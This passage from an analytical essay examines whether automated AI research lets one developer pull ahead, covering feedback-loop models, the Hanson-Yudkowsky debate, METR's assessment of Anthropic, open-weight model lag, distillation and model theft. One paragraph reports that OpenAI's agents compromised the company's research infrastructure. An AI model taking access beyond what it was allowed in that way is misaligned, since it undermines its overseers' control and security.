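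The value of r determines whether the gap then shrinks or grows. Suppose that each developer's software takes a month to double in efficiency when it first automates its research, and that the leader automates three months before the follower. With r at 0.7, the leader's software is about five times as efficient as the follower's when the follower automates. The leader's progress then slows first, and after ten months its software is less than twice as efficient as the follower's. With r at 3, the leader finishes its whole explosion before the follower's begins.

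If the leader hits a physical limit, a follower three months behind will hit the same limit three months later. So even an extreme intelligence explosion would give the leader only a temporary advantage in capability, unless the leader used those months to stop the follower or to gain something the follower couldn't copy.

### Better researchers still have to run experiments

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has to try it out, and experiments use computing power. On fixed hardware the number of researchers can double while the chips for experiments stay the same. Economists have two common ways of combining inputs like these. Let E be useful research effort, C the compute for experiments, L the labour of researchers and p the weight on compute. The Cobb-Douglas form is

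E = C^p × L^(1 − p),

and the CES form (for constant elasticity of substitution) is

E = [p × C^ρ + (1 − p) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

In the Cobb-Douglas form, more labour always helps, but each addition helps less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this form with equal weights, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. In the CES form, ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, compute caps research output however much labour is added. With equal weights and ρ at −1, a hundred times the labour gives slightly less than twice the output, compared with ten times in the Cobb-Douglas form.

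The condition for an explosion depends on the formula. Under Cobb-Douglas, r × (1 − p) must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2, the top of Davidson and Eth's range. Under CES with a negative ρ, progress eventually slows whatever the value of r, because research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. AI could still improve a lot before then if effort started far below its ceiling.

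Davidson and Eth reply, persuasively, that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same size, so C in effect grows along with L. The condition is then once again that r is greater than 1. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run, stop failing experiments early, or work on instructions and tools for existing models, which takes much less compute than training.

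One obstacle is that some ideas work, or fail, only at large scale. Davidson and Eth acknowledge that past researchers may have kept making progress because growing computing power gave them a new range of model sizes to explore every year or so. Researchers on fixed hardware would use up the easy ideas for one size and have no new sizes to explore. We can't test this explanation against the historical record, because hardware and software improved together at similar rates. A developer could learn more by holding some researchers' compute fixed for a year and measuring how much their progress slowed.

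Training time is a separate limit. The main training run for a frontier model can take months, and researchers can't use the model until it is finished, however many of them there are. Davidson and Eth expect this to delay an explosion more than prevent it, since a developer can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer can make each run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. That seems right for a loop lasting a year or two, but training time is a serious obstacle to one that is supposed to take weeks.

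### When does a follower with more chips overtake?

The leader in the three-month example had no more chips than the follower. Epoch AI's equation can also be used to compare a leader with a follower that has worse software but more hardware. Suppose that the leader's software is x times as efficient, and that the follower has m times the leader's compute. The follower's software improves at a higher percentage rate if

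m > x^(1 − 1/r).

When r is 1, the right side is 1, so any advantage in chips is enough for the follower. As r grows, the exponent approaches 1, and the follower needs a chip advantage almost as large as the leader's software advantage. If research also needs experiments, as in the Cobb-Douglas form, and both developers use the same share of their chips for them, the exponent falls to 1 − p − 1/r.

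| r | Compute a follower needs to start closing a 1.8-fold software gap | For a tenfold gap | For a tenfold gap, if experiments have a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.9 times the leader's | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

If the figure is below 1, a follower with fewer chips than the leader can narrow the gap, but it needs more chips than the leader to overtake. A follower eventually overtakes if the ratio of its chips to the leader's is above both 1 and the figure in the table, unless both reach a physical limit first.

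At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If r were 1.4 and research didn't depend on experiments, a developer with that advantage could overtake a rival whose software was up to four times as efficient as its own. If r were 3, it could overtake a rival whose software was only up to about 1.8 times as efficient, which is a three-month lead when effective compute grows tenfold a year. Google could also roughly double its AI developer's compute by taking chips from its other businesses, though this would seriously harm them.

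A fast loop of AI improving AI would leave no time to build new data centres, so developers would have to rely on the chips they owned or could rent at the start. The need for chips to run experiments is therefore a reason to expect the developer with the most chips to win an intelligence explosion if one happens, even if a rival has a better model. Many people treat this bottleneck mainly as a reason to doubt that an explosion will happen.

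### One project or the whole economy?

These calculations all leave out spillovers, meaning that the follower learns nothing from the leader. How much it would learn was central to an older dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. Yudkowsky expected a small team to make a few deep discoveries in private and build an AI that could then improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else. This would take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson expected progress to come from many places at once, though he thought Yudkowsky's scenario had a small chance of happening, enough to justify some people working on it.

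Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the loop to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of k new neutrons. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because some of the neutrons were released late. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, with the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, r determines whether the loop speeds up, but the length of each cycle matters as much to a rival trying to keep up.

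Yudkowsky also asked why the richest country doesn't keep getting further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. The reason is that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Early humans did keep getting further ahead of chimpanzees, because the genetic changes that improved human brains couldn't pass to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought AI projects resembled species more than countries, since each wrote its own code and could use little of anyone else's.

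Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, years ahead of everyone else, and used its own tools to improve them. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became dominant. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his similar view that innovation in general consists mostly of many small advances, with only an occasional big one.

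Hanson also thought that copying had become easier with each major transition in history. Humans replaced their nearest relatives almost completely. When farming spread, about half of the change came from farmers taking over land and about half from their neighbours copying them. In the Industrial Revolution, the first regions gained a more modest advantage, since others could copy them and they needed trading partners. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson argued, among other things, that the overall design of an AI system had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research. He also argued that better hardware seemed to drive better algorithms, which is the experiment bottleneck again.

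In the terms used here, Yudkowsky assumes that r is well above 1 inside a single project and that spillovers are close to zero. Hanson can accept that research speeds up further research across the world economy, but he assumes that each project produces only a small part of the total research and learns most of what it knows from others. Yudkowsky conceded that sharing would matter less the faster the feedback loop ran. In a deliberately absurd example, if a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in the same five seconds.

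The AI industry has developed differently from what either Hanson or Yudkowsky described. Hanson was arguing against a project that starts out tiny on a global scale, but the five largest American developers were together using more than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Yudkowsky's comparison with species also fits poorly, because the leading developers train similar kinds of model, so an idea that works in one company will often work in another. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth on spillovers, but that record comes from years when people did nearly all the research, and people spread ideas by talking and changing jobs.

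### Could a gradual takeoff still produce one winner?

Both sides of that debate tended to assume that one project could pull far ahead of the rest only if progress was very sudden. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). Kokotajlo granted that AI might transform the world gradually and in many places, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. A fleet from 1850 was useless against the ships of 1860. If change comes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

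Leads of a year or so are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought that an AI company could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to prevent leaks across a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years. Spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. Investors or a parent company could fund the AI company in the meantime. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff. The argument depends on spillovers staying small, but not on r being above 1 on fixed hardware.

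Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The three-month example works the same way, and it assumes that both projects keep all their ideas private. If most new ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks. For example, suppose the leader has 120 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 a month, so it is a year behind. Later, everyone gains about 100 ideas a month, nearly all of them public, and the leader has 150 ideas that the follower lacks. The lead in ideas has grown, but the follower is now only six weeks behind.

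This correction weakens the original argument a great deal. If the field sped up tenfold, a leader that depended mostly on public research would need ten times as many private ideas just to keep a one-year lead. According to the review, the argument could still hold if a single company did a large part of the important research itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30% share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. No AI developer had close to that share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But most of that compute was not used for AI research, so a leading developer's share of the research could have been considerably higher than its share of compute.

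## Is automated research already widening the gaps between developers?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, look for the start of such a loop inside the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

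### How firm is the doubling?

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the scores since October 2025 with those from March 2024 to October 2025. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that the comparison could include models the company never released.

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
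| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the test tasks are | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

A year at a pace of 1.9 produces nearly two years of progress at the old rate. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and under the one that gives the lowest estimate, there is almost no acceleration. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models can still argue for a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, with no other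 change of pace. That argument is much harder to make when the unreleased models are included.

The index alone is therefore fairly weak support for a doubling. METR's confidence rests largely on other evidence. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, withheld from the public a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its stated reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it.

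Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

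### How much of it is AI?

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Training compute is not the same as compute for experiments, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas form with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. AI's share of the speed-up then falls from 80% to 44%, and experiment compute gets 36%. Tadepalli concedes that this split assumes compute doesn't get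 more expensive as a company buys more of it. At Anthropic it did in the third quarter, which moves some of the credit back to AI.

One could also credit AI with both parts of the speed-up, since the extra chips were useful only because AI had produced more ideas to test. For competition between developers, it matters more that the speed-up seems to need both AI and extra chips. A developer with the same AI agents but fewer spare chips would gain less from them.

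### Cotra's route from a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons in three steps that if the company's overall progress has doubled, its researchers must be working about ten times as fast.

First, models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithmic improvements. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. With the growth rates used earlier, 2.5-fold a year for training compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms, they must improve about 2.9 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

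The second step weights labour and experiment compute equally and assumes that AI has increased only labour. The square-root rule from the last section then requires four to nine times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, while its human workforce and compute grow at about their old rates. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary help is roughly tenfold, though it could plausibly be substantially more or less.

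The second step is the most fragile. The table starts from the factor of 2.9 and leaves out the third step.

| Assumption about experiments | Researcher speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, experiment compute on its old path | 8.3 times |
| Labour weight of 0.55, experiment compute on its old path | 6.9 times |
| Labour weight of 0.55, experiment compute growing as fast as labour | 2.9 times |

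If Tadepalli is right about the chips, Anthropic would still progress at double its old pace even if its researchers were three times as fast rather than eight times.

Cotra finds support in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, where employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The polls are very loose evidence, as METR itself says. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

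Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its codebase, Fortune (2026) reports.

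Kwa (2026), also of METR but giving a personal view, uses this figure to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI-written code is also almost twice as long as it needs to be, the speed-up falls to about two. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5. It dates from July and excludes any help with reading, planning or analysis, so it doesn't contradict a higher figure for October. Still, with estimates ranging from 2.5 to 10, it is very uncertain how strong the loop already is.

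### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The ratio measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so an agent that works all night on a failed idea still raises it.

Other figures in the same report are closer to research output. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI's compute had also grown. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still choose what to work on. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it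 aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It gives no overall speed-up to compare with METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person, respectively. Mink suggests in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that such budgets, together with early access to new models, could add to a leading developer's advantage. A well-funded rival can match the budget, but it can't rent models that the leader hasn't released.

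METR's measurements of time horizons give an idea of how much that head start matters. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If internal models follow the same trend, a developer that uses a model for three months before selling it has agents with about 1.8 times the time horizon of any model its rivals can rent.

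Powerful agents can also slow their developer down. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In August it tightened security around its new Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Computing power for work on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. The developer with the most capable model will usually meet such problems first, so safety controls may delay a leader more than a follower, at least if the leader takes them seriously.

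### Is everyone faster, or only the leader?

METR studied one company and OpenAI described itself. Neither account covers how fast Google or the Chinese developers are accelerating, and the two use different measures. Doubling Anthropic's pace would widen its gap with other developers only if they were speeding up less.

Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader, and both gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the gap is 3.5 points. The leader then doubles its pace.

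| What the follower does | Gap after a year (points) | Gap after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace on the same day | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Doubles its pace three months later | 7 | 3 |
| Carries on at the old pace | 17.5 | 7.5 |

A gap that doubles in points therefore doesn't prove that the leader is accelerating more than the follower. In the middle row, the follower makes the same progress as the leader with a three-month delay. The gap grows in both points and time only in the last row.

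The public scores are very different from the last row. Over the year to September 2026, the second- and sixth-ranked developers moved closer to the first, and the third fell back by only one point. Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, rose from fifth place in September 2025 to level with OpenAI in late November 2026. So faster research at Anthropic coincided with a gap closing in the year that METR examined.

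The releases of autumn 2026 suggest that OpenAI was also improving faster. Its best score rose from 166 in early September to 174 in late November, while Anthropic's best rose from 164 to 174 over the autumn. OpenAI gained eight points in about twelve weeks, when a pace of 14 points a year would have added a little over three. We would not expect that if only Anthropic had doubled its pace. However, some of the rise could come from Epoch AI's recalculations, and one pair of releases is too little to establish a trend.

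The timing of releases is also consistent with a gap that isn't widening. Since Anthropic ended OpenAI's 180-day lead in June, each company has responded to the other's releases within about 80 days. If one were pulling away, the other would take longer each time to respond.

For a while, revenue gave a different impression. In May, Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. But Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, just when METR judged the company's research to be at its fastest.

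METR's estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models, but this does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's research is speeding up more than other developers' research. METR offers two other explanations. The narrower analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier scores and so exaggerated the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

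This evidence doesn't rule out a leader that began to pull away recently. METR (2026) calls capability growth a lagging measure, because it appears only once a finished model has the new abilities. Suppose the leader now progresses at 28 points a year and a follower at 21. The gap would grow by about 0.6 points a month, while a single release often moves the top score by two points or more. An advantage of that size would probably be visible in the public record by now if it had begun in autumn 2025, but one that began in August 2026 could not be seen there yet.

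### What data would settle it?

The most useful step would be for one evaluator to repeat METR's study at a second developer, using the same tests and dating each model from the day most employees could use it. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company may hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons. Epoch AI already tests whether progress across the field has accelerated by comparing how well a straight line, a line that changes slope, and several curves fit the data. Applying the same comparison to each developer's internal models would show whose progress had changed pace and when.

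Even two such studies might not be precise enough. If METR also found a speed-up of 1.9 at OpenAI, with the same margin of error, the true ratio between the two companies' speed-ups could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6. Evaluators would need to include more models, or use better measures than an index on which the newest models already score close to the maximum.

They would also need to know what else had changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would help distinguish the effect of faster researchers from the effect of running more experiments. During METR's visit, though, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety.

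The leading developer could measure its private advantage more directly by assigning research tasks at random, some to staff using its newest internal model and others to staff using the best model that any company can rent. METR has found that many programmers no longer want to work without AI, which makes it difficult to run a trial where one group has none, but in this experiment both groups would have AI. If they worked equally fast, rivals could get nearly the whole speed-up by renting a model. If the internal model instead made staff 1.5 times as fast, and labour and experiments had equal weight, the leader's algorithms would improve about 1.2 times as fast as those of a rival with the same number of chips. A rival with 50% more chips than the leader would cancel that advantage.

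## How fast do followers catch up, and can a leader stop them?

A rival with fewer chips and weaker research agents can still catch up by copying. Open-weight models are the best measure of how quickly this happens, because most of their developers have far less computing power than the leaders and anyone can test the models. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on sale.

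### How long is the lag?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open-weight model and the first day a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well. It uses scores from an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

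Measuring the lag only on release day makes followers look faster than they are, because the lag grows until their next release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it around the end of July, and its successor came out about three months later. Unless another open model beat K3 in the meantime, the lag had grown to about six months by the time the successor cut it to 64 days.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports scores on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* therefore puts the lag at six to seven months. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and a single test can give a very different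 result. For example, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat two newer American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known security flaws.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that on the institute's own hacking tests, leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on 70 short tasks and by almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks, where a model has to carry out dozens of steps unaided.

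| Estimate | What it covers | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 3 |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how open models' lag narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The lag has shown no steady trend since then. On the day that Raschka measured it at 93 days, Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would catch up completely.

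Measuring the gap in months also understates it. The four-month gap Epoch AI reports corresponds to an average of 8 points on its index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. One likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, because the first closed model to match its score, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had come out 71 days earlier. But GPT-4o scored 95.5 points to Llama's 86 on a combined score from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

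Open models also lag further behind on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. The true lag is therefore probably longer than the three or four months in the headlines, but still under a year.

### Is a model that comes six months late cheap?

Goldstein and Salib argue that followers will keep undercutting the leaders indefinitely. Training the world's best model is very expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap, so a leader can charge monopoly prices only for what no open model can do yet. They compare this to building a railway when construction costs halve every eight months, so that the first company to lay track soon faces a competitor that paid far less.

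An eight-month halving time, however, makes the same model only about 41% cheaper after six months. The saving reaches 65% after a year and 88% after two years. A follower that wants to match a billion-dollar model six months later would still need almost $600 million, unless it had some other advantage or settled for a slightly weaker model.

Their main historical example is DeepSeek V3, which cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, not six. GPT-4o is a closer match on timing. V3 came out seven months after it and nearly equaled it on SemiAnalysis' score, with 94.1 points to GPT-4o's 95.5. But the $100 million figure is for GPT-4, not GPT-4o, so the example doesn't show how much DeepSeek saved by being seven months late.

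Dylan Patel and other analysts also disputed the $5 million figure in January 2025, objecting that it leaves out the research DeepSeek needed to make V3 so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the figure for GPT-4 leaves out OpenAI's research too, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published its methods. They are right about a company that only wants another V3, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the frontier has to solve new problems with every generation or wait for somebody else to publish the solutions.

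A more recent pair of models supports Goldstein and Salib better. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the capabilities index, and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI. The compute needed to reach a given score usually falls by a factor of only about 1.6 over that time, which leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. Moonshot may have designed its model better, learned from the leaders, or tuned the model to the tests. Epoch AI also calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the real factor could be much smaller.

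### How does the knowledge get out?

Published research can give a follower the whole design of a system. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper. OpenAI and Anthropic built on it and overtook Google, which had more money and more computers. Leading developers now publish much less about their best models, so followers probably learn more from the published research of Chinese developers, who often describe their methods in detail, than from that of American ones.

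When people change jobs, they take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, and that can save a new employer months of computing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it passed OpenAI in revenue. In 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, 22 months after Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to recruit him. A leader in California can do little to stop such moves, because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Nobody has measured how much time these moves save, but they are probably one reason the leading American developers have stayed so close to one another.

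Open-weight releases let newcomers start a few months behind the frontier without paying for the original training run. Newcomers can study the model, train it further and run it on their own chips. The OECD thinks this has lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on incumbents' prices. But the leaders keep their best models closed, so open releases mostly spread knowledge that followers already have.

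With distillation, a follower can learn directly from a closed model. It sends the leader's model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that it greatly reduced their costs and development times. They also accused DeepSeek of using it to train V3. If that is true, V3 was cheap partly because American developers had paid for some of the work behind it.

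The agencies describe billions of tokens in millions of exchanges. Prices in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) imply that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so ten billion would cost only $200,000. But DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. Distillation using billions of tokens could make a model much better at reasoning or writing code, but the follower would first have to build a capable model by other means.

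*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot denies K3's progress came from distillation and credits its own changes to the model's design. After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, which many people took as proof that they had depended on it. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap with the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to 3. 佘 considers this a clear counterexample. The result is evidence against total dependence on distillation, but the defences may also have failed to keep Moonshot out.

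Theft could give a follower the finished model. A trillion parameters, at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a thief with enough chips could run the model without knowing how to train it. The thief would fall behind again with the leader's next release, unless it could steal that too. Stolen designs take longer to use than a stolen model, as the Soviet Union found with the atomic bomb. Of the ways followers catch up, theft is the hardest to judge the size of, because successful thieves keep quiet and their victims may not know.

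### Who can manage with last season's model?

For routine work, an older model is often good enough and much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work such as back-office tasks.

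A follower's price advantage can disappear when mistakes are expensive. Suppose the leader's model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while the follower's costs $5 and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures do no harm, a finished job costs $25 with the leader's model and $12.50 with the follower's. If each failure wastes $100 of an employee's time, those costs rise to $50 and $162.50. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave models its own office work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The main Chinese developers, most of which publish their models, also earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Distrust of Chinese suppliers and low prices explain some of that gap, but many customers evidently pay for the best models.

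An attacker needs a model that can beat the target's defences, but it may not need the best model in the world. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good open ones. Similarly, an army's six-month-old system may be enough against an unprepared opponent but nearly useless against one that spent those six months preparing for it.

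AI researchers probably lose the most by using older models. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, six-month-old agents can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest ones can. But not all research needs the newest model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that some AI researchers kept using its predecessor, GLM-5.2, because it was fast and no outside company could change it while they worked.

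### What would it cost a leader to stop the leaks?

A leader can't do much about the falling cost of training, because the whole field contributes to it. Governments can slow some followers by limiting chip exports. The leader can try to protect its methods, its models' answers and the models themselves.

Keeping methods secret does a company little harm at first. Anthropic, for instance, had METR publish its report without details that could help other developers. Secrecy does more harm when a company also has to hide results from its own staff, since researchers who can't see one another's work will repeat it. Secrecy also discourages people who want to publish, and a rival may make the same discovery anyway.

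To block distillation, a developer has to recognise it among ordinary use. A distillation effort that used ten billion tokens would be about 0.01% of what Microsoft's AI service handled in one quarter of 2025. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that spread their requests over many providers, share premium subscriptions and hide behind networks of proxies. Stricter identity checks and limits on resellers would stop some of these companies, but would also turn away honest customers. A developer can also hide its model's reasoning, but customers use that reasoning to check the model's work.

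Protecting a model better against theft means giving fewer people and programs access to it, which slows research. OpenAI's tighter security in August, for example, left much less computing power for work on its Astra-class models.

Restricting who can use the strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, protects them from distillation much better, because followers without access can't collect the models' answers to train on. The OECD warns that this can favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Followers sometimes restrict access too. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, which delayed its wider use.

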